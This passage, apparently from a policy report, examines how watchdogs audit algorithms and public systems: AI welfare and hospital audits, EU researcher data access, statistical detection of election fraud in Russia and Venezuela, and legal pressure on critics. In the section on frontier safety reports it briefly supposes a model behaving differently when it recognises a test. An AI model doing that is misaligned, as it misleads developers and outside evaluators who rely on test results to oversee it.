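Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, shows what happens when a funder wants the results out. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas's audit and published it in full in 2021. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard call it a second-party audit in one place and a third-party audit in another; the developer cooperated and supplied the data, so it counts as second-party here.)

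The published figures let doctors see a trade-off that the developer had made for them. The model predicted that 31% of the men in the sample would die in hospital, and 17% did. For women, it predicted 26%, and 12% died. The developer had deliberately made the model overestimate, to keep missed cases down to 5 or 6%. A hospital might well accept that, since a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time. But the model was also more likely to miss women under 40 who were deteriorating, and Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about this. Readers can also see that the evidence is limited, since all the records came from one hospital in southern Brazil, although the system ran in 40 hospitals and clinics and each hospital negotiated its own alert thresholds.

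Amnesty International had no such funder when it tried and failed to audit Samagra Vedika, Telangana's welfare system. The system uses software from the company Posidex for entity resolution, which means comparing pairs of records from large databases to determine whether they belong to the same person. If the software matches a widow to a stranger who owns a car, the state may decide that she is too rich for subsidised food.

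Amnesty International spent a year designing the audit and trying to carry it out, according to its *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amnesty International urges governments to ensure automated welfare systems protect human rights* quotes Amnesty's complaint that buying such software from private companies makes it harder for civil society and journalists to investigate. The state and its supplier can then each direct investigators to the other.

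Reporters got further by looking for people who had lost their food rations. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* put the number wrongly denied food in Telangana at more than 15,000. An Al Jazeera investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site described a woman who lost her rations because an algorithm wrongly recorded her family as owning a car. A senior Telangana official responded that the old system of in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt. That may be true, but the state can't convincingly show that the software makes fewer mistakes than its officials did as long as it denies outsiders access to the new system. The 15,000 figure alone doesn't give an error rate.

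In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the city's facial recognition system in court as unconstitutional. In 2022 the court ordered a technical examination, which revealed searches for people who were not on the fugitive list. An ordinary test of the software's accuracy would not have found this, because the fault lay in how officials used it. Finding it required the power to demand records of the system's use.

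A court can force an owner to give access to a system, which neither Eticas nor Amnesty could do. But this requires lawyers, judges who are willing to rule against the police, and officials who obey the ruling. In an article for the Pulitzer Center, a reporter who investigated welfare algorithms in India describes how an appeal authority told an official to hand over files, but the official never did.

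### The European route for researchers

The European Union has tried to give researchers a right of access that doesn't depend on a funder or a lawsuit. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 of these services after the latest additions in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

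The article lets researchers request data in two ways. Under paragraph 12, researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a platform for data already publicly accessible on its service. Under paragraph 4, "vetted" researchers can request internal data, such as moderation records and logs of what users were shown (Ohme and Seiling, *Finally, Access*, 2026).

To qualify as vetted, researchers must belong to a research institution, which excludes most journalists, and be independent of commercial interests. They must be able to protect the data and must study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The European Commission (2025) also requires them to commit to publishing their results free of charge, so a sponsor could not suppress the results as the ministry's sponsors suppressed the child-welfare audit.

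The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve a request. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, but it only gives an opinion. Ireland's coordinator was the one that decided for 15 of the 25 services the rules covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). After an approval, the platform can still ask for changes to the request, go to mediation or challenge it in court, as the law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. If a platform simply refuses, the European Commission can fine it. Fines under the Act go up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*.

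The vetted route opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September, nearly 11 months after the route opened, they had approved none of them, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS. Bruns (2026) wrote up the keynote the same day in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

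*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one rejected team's application. The two researchers and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and Ireland's regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 on five of seven points. They had not shown that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also not said enough about their commercial independence, their security, why they needed so much data, or what they could publish without exposing users.

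Two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, and the team included a legal scholar. If they failed, a small institute with no lawyer has little chance. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before the regulator had issued most of its guidance, though, and they accept that data on Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities" deserves strict safeguards. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure for the whole university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the beginning. This may be good advice for a large university, but it favours the watchdogs that already have the most resources.

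Bruns writes that researchers' reports and the platforms' own figures suggest X rejects about three-quarters of requests for public data, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly over access to public data.

Researchers outside the EU can use both routes in principle. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) discusses X's rejection of some researchers because they were outside the EU. But the law only covers risks in the EU. A Kenyan university could ask how TikTok's recommendations affected an election in Romania, but not one in Kenya. Kenya might still benefit indirectly, since a fault in a ranking algorithm that runs in both countries would probably affect both. But the language, voters and moderators would be different, so finding no problem in Europe would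 be poor evidence that there was none in Kenya.

Article 40 has only begun to apply to AI. In the first week of the new rules, the NGO AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI-written summary at the top. ChatGPT was added to the list on 31 August 2026, and its duties start in January 2027. The Commission classed it as a search engine, and it is still unclear how far the rules cover ordinary conversations with the chatbot, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Article 40 does not cover welfare software, no matter how many people the software scores.

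### Reasons to refuse access, and possible answers

Developers and ministries have some good reasons to keep outsiders away. Records about children or welfare claimants are private, and outsiders have misused such data before. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for a political consultancy. A frontier developer also has to worry that someone will steal its model's weights or publish ways to get around its safeguards. Companies don't want competitors to learn their methods. A welfare ministry can argue that claimants who know exactly what raises a fraud score will hide it.

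These reasons apply to some findings much more than to others. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a model misses 27% of cases, and a fraudster gains nothing from learning that the scores run too high for foreign surnames. During the debate over Article 40, researchers pointed out that platforms also weaken their case on privacy when they sell the same data. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, industry also worried about "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests with no clear purpose. Researchers replied that they can't specify exactly which data would reveal an undiscovered risk. The regulator's complaint that Goanta and Iamnitchi had not justified the data they requested suggests that this problem will come up often.

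Secure rooms are the usual answer to the privacy problem. Outsiders analyse the records on a computer system that they can't copy from, and take away only results that someone has checked for personal details. The invented ministry could use one with very little risk to privacy, because the comparison of about 700 local and 700 foreign surnames suggested earlier needs only the group each claimant's surname belongs to and whether the software raised a flag. The ministry could remove the names before the watchdog arrived.

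But a secure room contains only what its host puts there. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's existing data service for researchers as mysteriously incomplete and buggy, and a ministry could likewise leave out the claimants with the most embarrassing scores. The watchdog should draw its own random sample from the full list and compare the totals with published statistics. Peer reviewers usually can't see the data, so a second team needs access to repeat part of the work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Whoever checks the results before release should be able to remove personal details and usable attack instructions, but not unwelcome conclusions. Otherwise a thorough audit could go unread, as the child-welfare audit did.

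Many companies' terms of use forbid the probing that an audit needs, and a researcher who ignores them may lose her account or face a lawsuit. A legal safe harbour is a promise, in the terms or in law, that this won't happen to people who test in good faith. That would normally mean leaving other users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. The promise has to cover accounts as well as lawsuits, because a company can end a study by blocking the researcher. It also gives little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, since the company could easily exclude its harshest critics.

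Existing legal protection for researchers is patchy. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is a poor fit for tests for racial bias, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

Even a generous safe harbour protects only people who can already reach the system. It would have covered the Indian researchers who tested commercial face recognition, but it would not have helped Amnesty in Telangana, where there was no public version to test, or anyone who wanted to examine the child-welfare model. In those cases, somebody with power over the systems' owners would have had to demand access, and a secure room would have made that demand harder to refuse.

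## Finding wrongdoing from public records alone

Outsiders who cannot compel access to a system can still use the records its owner must publish by law. Election results are a good test of how much such records reveal, because many countries publish them for every polling station and anyone can download them. In September 2026 a few analysts and exiled journalists used polling-station results to estimate how many votes in a Russian parliamentary election were fake.

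The election for the State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, ran from 18 to 20 September. It was the first since Golos, the main independent monitoring group, closed after its co-chair was prosecuted. Nearly all of Russia's independent media now work from exile, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026). The Central Election Commission gave the ruling party, United Russia, about 58% of the party-list vote. Within two days of the polls closing, the exiled outlets Novaya Gazeta Europe and IStories had each estimated the party's real share at 34 or 35% (Meduza, 2026).

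Both used a method developed by Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who began analysing Russian results in 2007. He built on the work of John Brady Kiesling, an American diplomat who first studied how the candidates' vote shares varied with turnout.

### How Shpilkin's method counts surplus votes

An official who stuffs a ballot box for one party raises both that party's share of the vote and the polling station's turnout. Analysts looking for this fraud assume that honest differences in turnout don't change the balance between the parties. If the leading party does better where turnout is higher, they treat its extra votes as suspect.

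The analyst first plots every polling station on a graph, with turnout along the bottom and the leading party's share up the side. Stations with honest counts form a cloud, and stuffed ones trail away towards the top right like a comet's tail. The analyst then picks a range of turnout in which the leading party's share is not yet rising, and divides the party's votes there by the votes for all its rivals. This ratio, *r*, is the number of votes the leading party would normally get for each vote that goes to a rival. For every station,

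surplus = leading party's votes − *r* × rivals' votes.

Here are four invented stations with 1,000 registered voters each:

| Station | Turnout | Leading party | Rivals | Expected for leading party | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 80 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 27% | 90 | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 320 | 180 | 90 | 230 |
| D | 80% | 650 | 150 | 75 | 575 |

Turnout looks ordinary at A and B, where the leading party has 170 votes and its rivals have 340, so *r* is 0.5. At D, the rivals have 150 votes, so the leading party would normally have 75, but the station reported 650. Across all four stations, the surplus is 805 of the party's 1,140 votes. The party's official share is 63%, but without the surplus it would be 33%.

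Khairutdinov (2026), in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, looked for fabricated votes for IStories using data that another analyst, Petr Zhizhin, had compiled from the election commission's website when 94% of the count was in. Khairutdinov took 20–29% as ordinary turnout and found a surplus of about 18.4 million among United Russia's 30 million paper votes.

Anyone can roughly check that figure. At ordinary turnout, United Russia had about 35 votes for every 65 that went to its rivals, so *r* is about 0.54. Officially it had 58 for every 42, a ratio of 1.38. Since 0.54 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.39, about 39% of its official votes fit the ratio at ordinary turnout and 61%, or 18.3 million, do not. The 18 million is calculated from the 35%, so it is not separate evidence, and both depend on whether the stations with ordinary turnout are representative of the rest of Russia.

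### Could the pattern be honest?

If rural voters turn out more and also favor the government more, the graph will have a tail even without fraud. Station C might be a farming town where 500 people really voted, in which case the method would treat 230 genuine votes as fakes. *On statistical researches of parliament elections in Russian Federation, 04.12.2011* (2012) raised such natural explanations against Shpilkin's analysis of the 2011 Duma election, and argued that the same tests give "challenging" results in other countries. The objection held for Georgia's 2024 election, where, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Dream statistics* (2024), it was practically impossible to tell falsification from regional voting patterns.

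In Russia, the case for fraud rests on more than the tail. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (2014) found that from 2004 onwards too many polling stations reported whole-number percentages, and that these stations clustered in certain regions. Rural loyalty might explain high turnout, but it would not explain why station after station reported exactly 80%. Shpilkin (2012), in *Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis*, found both the tail and a separate cluster of stations with turnout near 95%. Meduza (2026) pointed out in its own analysis of the Duma results that the anomalies can stop when an observer turns up at a station that used to have them.

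*Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2024) adds physical evidence from a council election in Vlasikha, a town near Moscow, where voting lasted three days and officials kept each day's ballots overnight in sealed bags. Observers recorded the order in which officials later read out the votes. In an honest count, ballots for different candidates come out mixed. At one station, three packs of identical ballots interrupted the sequence. They totaled 129 ballots, exactly the number that had been in the bag from the first day.

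At five of the nine stations, the chance of such patterns arising naturally was less than one in a billion. Photographs and videos also showed that someone had replaced the sealing tape on many of the bags, and in one case the whole bag, with duplicates that had the same serial numbers. The physical and statistical evidence both indicated fraud at seven stations and an honest count at one. At the ninth, only the statistics showed fraud. These statistics were different from Shpilkin's and required people in the room, but they make it harder to believe that strange Russian results usually have innocent explanations.

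### What the method misses

Widespread fraud is easier to detect, but it leaves fewer honest stations from which to estimate the real result. Meduza plotted 82,124 polling stations, about 85% of the total. In 2021 most stations were in a core where turnout was 35–40% and United Russia had about 30% of the vote. By 2026 the tail had thickened and the core was small and thin. Leonid Volkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, an opposition group, objected that the method works only with a clear core of honest stations and relatively few dishonest ones. In the 2024 presidential election the core disappeared, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 22 million fake votes cast for Putin in presidential election* (2024) concluded that it was virtually impossible to establish the real shares.

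Officials can also falsify results without stuffing ballot boxes. In *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, Shukshin (2026) calls Shpilkin his teacher but declined to use his method for this election. Shukshin found signs of manipulation in about one in twenty sets of Moscow results. Among 73 changes to the published data, he found no ballot stuffing, only votes switched from one party to another.

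Switching votes leaves turnout unchanged, and it can make the method's estimate of fraud too low or too high. At a station with ordinary turnout, it raises *r*, so the method misses some fraud elsewhere. At a station with high turnout, each switched vote adds one to United Russia and takes one from its rivals, so the method counts it as 1 + 0.54 = 1.54 surplus votes. Golos described a similar estimate for 2024 as a minimum, saying that the method measures only stuffing. That is probably right when most of the fraud is stuffing, but switching could make the estimate too high.

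Estimates of fraudulent votes in 2026 range from 9 million to 18 million, according to Shukshin. At the lowest estimate, if 9 million of United Russia's 30 million paper votes were stuffed ballots, its real share of the paper vote was about 49%. If officials instead took those votes from other parties, its share was about 41%. The public records are therefore good evidence that the party did not win a majority of the paper vote, but much weaker evidence that it won 35% rather than, say, 40%.

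It is not entirely clear what the method should count. *Elections and statistics* (2012) raises the question of how to treat people who vote under pressure. A nurse whose hospital orders her to vote, and who chooses United Russia to be safe, may add to the surplus even though her ballot is real.

The method does not work for online votes. About 80% of Moscow's votes were electronic, and the commission published the city's results without a breakdown by polling station. Khairutdinov therefore left out Moscow, as well as the online votes in 32 regions. Podlazov and Makarov had the same difficulty in Vlasikha, where the online precincts produced no ballots to examine and no sequence of votes to test. Moving votes online leaves outsiders with less to check, which can benefit an election authority even if it falsifies none of those votes.

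A copy of the original record can sometimes prove fraud that statistics only suggest. At polling station 2700 in western Moscow, the original tally sheet gave United Russia 21.5%, behind both the Communist Party and the New People party. The commission's final figures gave United Russia 86.8%. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) reports that a member of the election commission had to "fight" to obtain the original. Comparing the two results requires no theory about rural turnout, but it proves fraud at only one station.

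### How Venezuelans collected four-fifths of the tally sheets

Venezuela's opposition obtained copies of voting machine tally sheets from most of the country after the presidential election of 28 July 2024. Shortly after midnight, the electoral council had declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2%, against 44.2% for Edmundo González. The council blamed a cyberattack for its failure to post results by polling station, and it never released them in any form. Kronick (2024) explains in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* that the law requires the council to publish the result of every voting machine. It had failed to do so only twice since the country adopted electronic voting in 2004.

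The machines produce two paper records. Each voter chooses on a touchscreen, checks a printed receipt and drops it in a box. When the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet, called an *acta*, before it sends the results to the council. About half of the machines are then chosen by lot on the spot, and poll workers count their paper receipts in public and compare the totals.

The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) describes the sheet's security features: special paper, the signatures of poll workers and party witnesses, a digital signature, a QR code containing the results, and a hash. The hash is a code calculated from the machine's own vote record, and it changes completely if anyone alters that record. Party witnesses have a legal right to an official copy of the sheet, according to The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted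 in Venezuela*.

The opposition posted sheets from 24,532 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7%. They gave González 67.1% of the vote and Maduro 30.4%. The sheets were not a random sample like those used in quick counts, so the missing stations might have been Maduro's best. The Carter Center therefore considered the worst case. González led by 3,915,001 votes, and the missing stations had only 3,576,544 registered voters. If every one of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by about 338,000 votes.

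That margin was surprisingly thin. González's lead equalled about 22% of the registered voters at the stations with sheets. For a share *c* of all registered voters, the worst-case test requires

0.22 × *c* > 1 − *c*,

which means that *c* must be above roughly 82%. The opposition's sheets covered stations with 83% of registered voters. If the missing stations had the same 60% turnout as the others, 73% would have been enough even with every vote going to Maduro. A closer election would have required almost every sheet.

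After Belarus's 2020 presidential election, an analyst had so few digitised records that the estimate of the result depended almost entirely on a correction for suspicious votes. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) reports that the digitised protocols covered only 16% of the count. Taken at face value, they gave Alexander Lukashenka 55% and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 30%. After studying how Lukashenka's votes rose with turnout, the analyst concluded that she had won with around 70%.

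### Checking that the sheets were real

Once the sheets were online, small teams could check them. The Carter Center compared the transcribed results of 100 randomly chosen stations with the photographs and found no discrepancies. For its *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), MOE Colombia, an election-observation group, built its own database from 21,952 sheets and found that the QR codes matched it. It also examined at least 100 sheets after claims on social media about repeated signatures, and found one pair that looked similar.

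Other checks were more limited. The Associated Press decoded almost 24,000 tally sheets and found González far ahead, but could not verify that the sheets were authentic (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, *AP review*, 2024). The UN Panel of Experts found every security feature on a small sample of sheets and considered those features very difficult to fabricate, but did not review the vote totals (*Interim Report*, 2024).

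Maduro and his campaign manager objected that some sheets lacked signatures. Garcia Cano and colleagues note that soldiers, police and ruling-party loyalists had kept some opposition witnesses from entering polling stations or signing. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery, though it makes that sheet harder to authenticate.

The better argument against forgery is its difficulty. Forgers would have needed thousands of sheets with the correct codes and poll workers' names within days. The results would also have had to match the receipts that neighbours had just counted in public and the photographs that strangers were posting from polling stations. The ruling party's witnesses had copies of the same sheets, so the party could have exposed a forgery by publishing a few genuine ones that disagreed. Neither the party nor the council produced any evidence for Maduro's victory,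 but he still began a new term.

The head of the Carter Center's mission told diplomats that "tens of thousands of poll watchers" from both sides had collected the paper records, CBS News reported. Her own mission had 17 people and visited 68 polling stations, so it could check a collection that large but was too small to have gathered it.

Copies also had to be out of the government's reach. Masked assailants ransacked the opposition's headquarters that Friday and took documents. By then voters had been looking up scanned sheets online for days, and the opposition released the full set the same day.

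Venezuela's government had paid for the voting system that exposed it. Kronick argues that Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, installed machines with a paper trail because he was popular and wanted to defend real victories against false accusations. The records helped the government in 2013, when the opposition challenged Maduro's narrow win and a full count of the receipts did not overturn it. Rulers may be most willing to accept strict record-keeping when they expect it to make them look good, which is a reason to demand it early.

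The system also improved because losers complained. In 2004, the council chose only 1% of the boxes for a hand count, and the sample turned out not to be random. It later raised the share to about half and let people at each polling station draw lots to choose the boxes.

### Which records are hard to fake

The Russian and Venezuelan analysts could do so much because the records were detailed. Manipulation that is hidden in a national total can show up as inconsistencies among the results from tens of thousands of polling stations. Publication was also compulsory, so a gap in the records was itself suspicious. In Moscow, the rules allowed the commission to publish online votes without this detail, so the analysts had no data to test.

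The records must also be hard to falsify consistently. Many Russian officials seem to have invented election results separately and carelessly, leaving round numbers and repeated percentages. One central computer could much more easily produce fake results with natural-looking variation. Statistical checks are therefore weakest where a single organisation generates all the records, which is the usual situation with AI. The best protection is a copy held by someone else, because a forger would have to match it and could not change it.

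### Registers of algorithms

Public registers of algorithms mostly fail the first of these tests. A typical entry describes what a system is for and who runs it, but gives no monthly or office-level figures for the system's decisions. A reporter can learn from it that the welfare score exists, which is valuable, but not whether the score is biased.

The registers are also patchy. Few countries require public bodies to disclose their systems, and even a requirement may achieve little. Britain told its central government departments in 2024 to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but the site held only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a database of high-risk systems but hides entries on policing, migration and border control from the public.

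A small watchdog can estimate how much a register leaves out by comparing it with records that officials made for another purpose, such as contract notices. Suppose the register lists 30 systems, and the watchdog finds 20 in contract notices, only 6 of which are on the register. The register then seems to contain 6 in 20, or 30%, of all systems, which suggests a total of

30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100.

This estimate assumes that systems in contract notices are as likely as any others to be on the register. Software that a ministry builds itself may appear on neither list, so the true total could be higher. Still, an NGO could ask the ministry about each of the 14 unregistered systems by name.

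### Incident reports and safety reports

Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet. An outsider could compare the reports with press stories and users' complaints, but only if the reports are public and specific. California's frontier-AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. The state is to publish an anonymised yearly summary starting in 2027, which will give analysts overall figures but no breakdown by developer.

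The safety reports that frontier developers publish with their models are much more detailed. But the developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, and no independent observer keeps a copy. An analyst can still compare one report with the last and ask why the developer dropped a test or changed a threshold.

Outsiders who have the questions and settings can also repeat some of the published tests on the released model and get an independent reading, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges did. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, though, the results could mislead both the company and the outsiders. Outsiders cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. For those models, the closest equivalent to a Venezuelan party witness would be an employee who kept the original results, and her employer could probably sue her for sharing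 them.

### Outcome data by group

Records of what happened to people are the closest equivalent to polling-station results. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, used Florida's public-records law to obtain the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one county. They matched the scores with court records from the following two years. Among defendants who were not charged with new crimes in that time, 45% of Black people had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white people.

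The scores and the court records came from different offices, which made them hard to falsify together. But as with Russian turnout, people disagreed about what a fair pattern would look like. The software's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides could argue from the same records, and other researchers could check them.

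The invented welfare ministry could publish a monthly table for each local office showing how many claimants were scored, flagged, cut off and reinstated on appeal, split by local and foreign surnames. It would have to merge very small groups to protect privacy. If some offices had not yet adopted the software, an analyst could use them as a baseline, as Shpilkin used polling stations with ordinary turnout. Higher rates at the other offices might have a legitimate cause, so the table would more often show where to investigate than prove bias.

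The ministry could still invent the table, since it holds all the data. Doing so would be much harder if every claimant received a signed notice giving her score, the decision and a code that anyone could verify, because thousands of people outside the ministry would hold a piece of the record. González's supporters needed about 82% coverage to prove who had won, but an NGO could expose a false total with much less. If the ministry reported 250 suspensions at one office, 251 valid suspension notices from different people there would prove the figure too low.

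## How watchdogs are silenced

A watchdog that has gathered proof still has to publish it, and the organisation it embarrasses can make that difficult or risky. The methods range from refusing a request for data to jailing the person who asked. Harsher methods usually silence people more reliably, but they require more power and can backfire if the public sides with the watchdog.

An institution that wants to silence a watchdog loses least by refusing it access. When Telangana turned Amnesty away, Amnesty lost a year's work, and the state gave up only a chance to show that its software was accurate. But a watchdog that is refused access can still look elsewhere, as reporters did when they found people whose rations had stopped. Stopping those reporters too would require making their work expensive or dangerous.

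### X's lawsuit against a research group

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published studies that found more antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts on the platform X after Elon Musk bought it. X sued in July 2023. It accused CCDH of obtaining data improperly, cherry-picking posts and running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising, the news site YubaNet reported.

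X had an arguable claim that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, or copying them in bulk with software. But the losses X claimed came from advertisers' reactions to CCDH's reports, and X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the case. The judge wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

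Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the plaintiff can harm the defendant without winning, because defending the suit is expensive and stressful. EFF, the Knight First Amendment Institute and others filed a joint brief against X in this case.

X appealed, but the judges seemed unconvinced at a hearing around the end of September 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. By then CCDH had needed lawyers for more than three years to defend reports that no court had found to be wrong. X also had to pay lawyers and drew more attention to the reports, but a large company can withstand both.

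### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can impose legal costs on a watchdog without suing it. In an American lawsuit, either side can use a subpoena to demand documents from outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a suit by Musk to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. One was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Another was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53, California's frontier-AI law.

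OpenAI had grounds to ask some questions. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Musk owned a competing AI company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine way to learn who funded the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. A watchdog that expects companies to disclose conflicts of interest should be ready to disclose its own. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk had never funded them.

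But the demands went well beyond Musk. Kwon published the nine requests sent to Encode, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company, reproduces them. OpenAI asked for every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, all Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance, and everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon replied that lawyers normally begin with broad language and narrow it by negotiation. That is often true, but a three-person group needs a lawyer to negotiate. It is also hard to see what a state law on AI transparency had to do with Musk's suit.

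The court also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's inquiries. In August 2025 a magistrate judge at least temporarily blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling was not limited to the nonprofits.

OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk, but the demands it attached were far too broad. Johnston and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, believe the company meant to intimidate, though the broad demands do not prove that. Whatever the motive, the danger to a watchdog's sources is the same. Former OpenAI employees had spoken to the Midas Project in confidence, and Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that Johnston said the company wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken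 to". An engineer who read that might well decide not to speak to him.

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 bill would have taken at least 40% of the Midas Project's income for the year. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal claims, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute.

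OpenAI gained little from the subpoenas. Encode refused to hand over its private communications and said the company never answered its objection. Johnston also avoided handing over everything OpenAI requested. SB 53 became law. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The public criticism probably did OpenAI more harm than the legal expense.

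### Bank accounts and tax status in India

Governments can target a watchdog's income directly. In India, this has happened to Amnesty and to The Reporters' Collective, which investigated Telangana's welfare software.

Amnesty's Indian branch stopped work and laid off its staff in September 2020, after the authorities froze its bank accounts. The government said that Amnesty had evaded the law on foreign donations by bringing money in as commercial investment. Amnesty denied this and called the freeze a reprisal for its reports on Kashmir and the Delhi police. Governments can legitimately investigate disguised foreign funding, but the freeze ended the branch's work before any court had decided whether the branch had broken the law.

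The Reporters' Collective announced in January 2025 that the tax authorities had cancelled its nonprofit status, on the ground that its journalism served no public purpose. That is a strange conclusion about reporters who had documented thousands of people wrongly losing their food. With little more than a letter, the government made their stories harder to fund and forced them to spend time contesting the decision, without forbidding any story.

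American nonprofits fear similar treatment. *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), a partisan document published by House Administration Committee Democrats in the run-up to the midterm elections, accuses the Trump administration of turning the IRS against nonprofits it dislikes. It also objects to proposed rules that would tie federal grants to the administration's priorities. The claim that these measures are coordinated is harder to establish than the measures themselves, but even an uncoordinated measure could close a group that depends on one grant.

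### Foreign-agent laws in the United States

Watchdogs in poor countries often have no domestic funders, so they take money from abroad, and their opponents can then use laws on foreign influence against them. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), for example, requires people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register and disclose the relationship. The principal can be a government, a company or a private person.

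The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has a sensible purpose. In May 2026 prosecutors convicted David Rivera, a former congressman they accused of taking millions of dollars to lobby secretly for Venezuelan interests, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. A senator had asked the Justice Department to look into Rivera six years earlier, so such requests are not always baseless. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists the senator's letter among dozens of these requests from members of both parties.

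In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked the department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. In a partisan press release from the Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he argued that the Centre had lobbied officials, commented on federal proposals and co-hosted a conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute without registering. It is fair to ask whether a British organisation that lobbies in Washington needs to register, but Cruz named no secret payment or instruction from a foreign government, and much of the activity he listed took place in the open.

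His letter also quotes the Act in a way that makes foreign financing seem sufficient on its own. The Act's words about financing describe whoever gives the orders, so somebody must still be acting at another's order or request. This difference matters a great deal to a watchdog that has a foreign grant but doesn't take orders from abroad.

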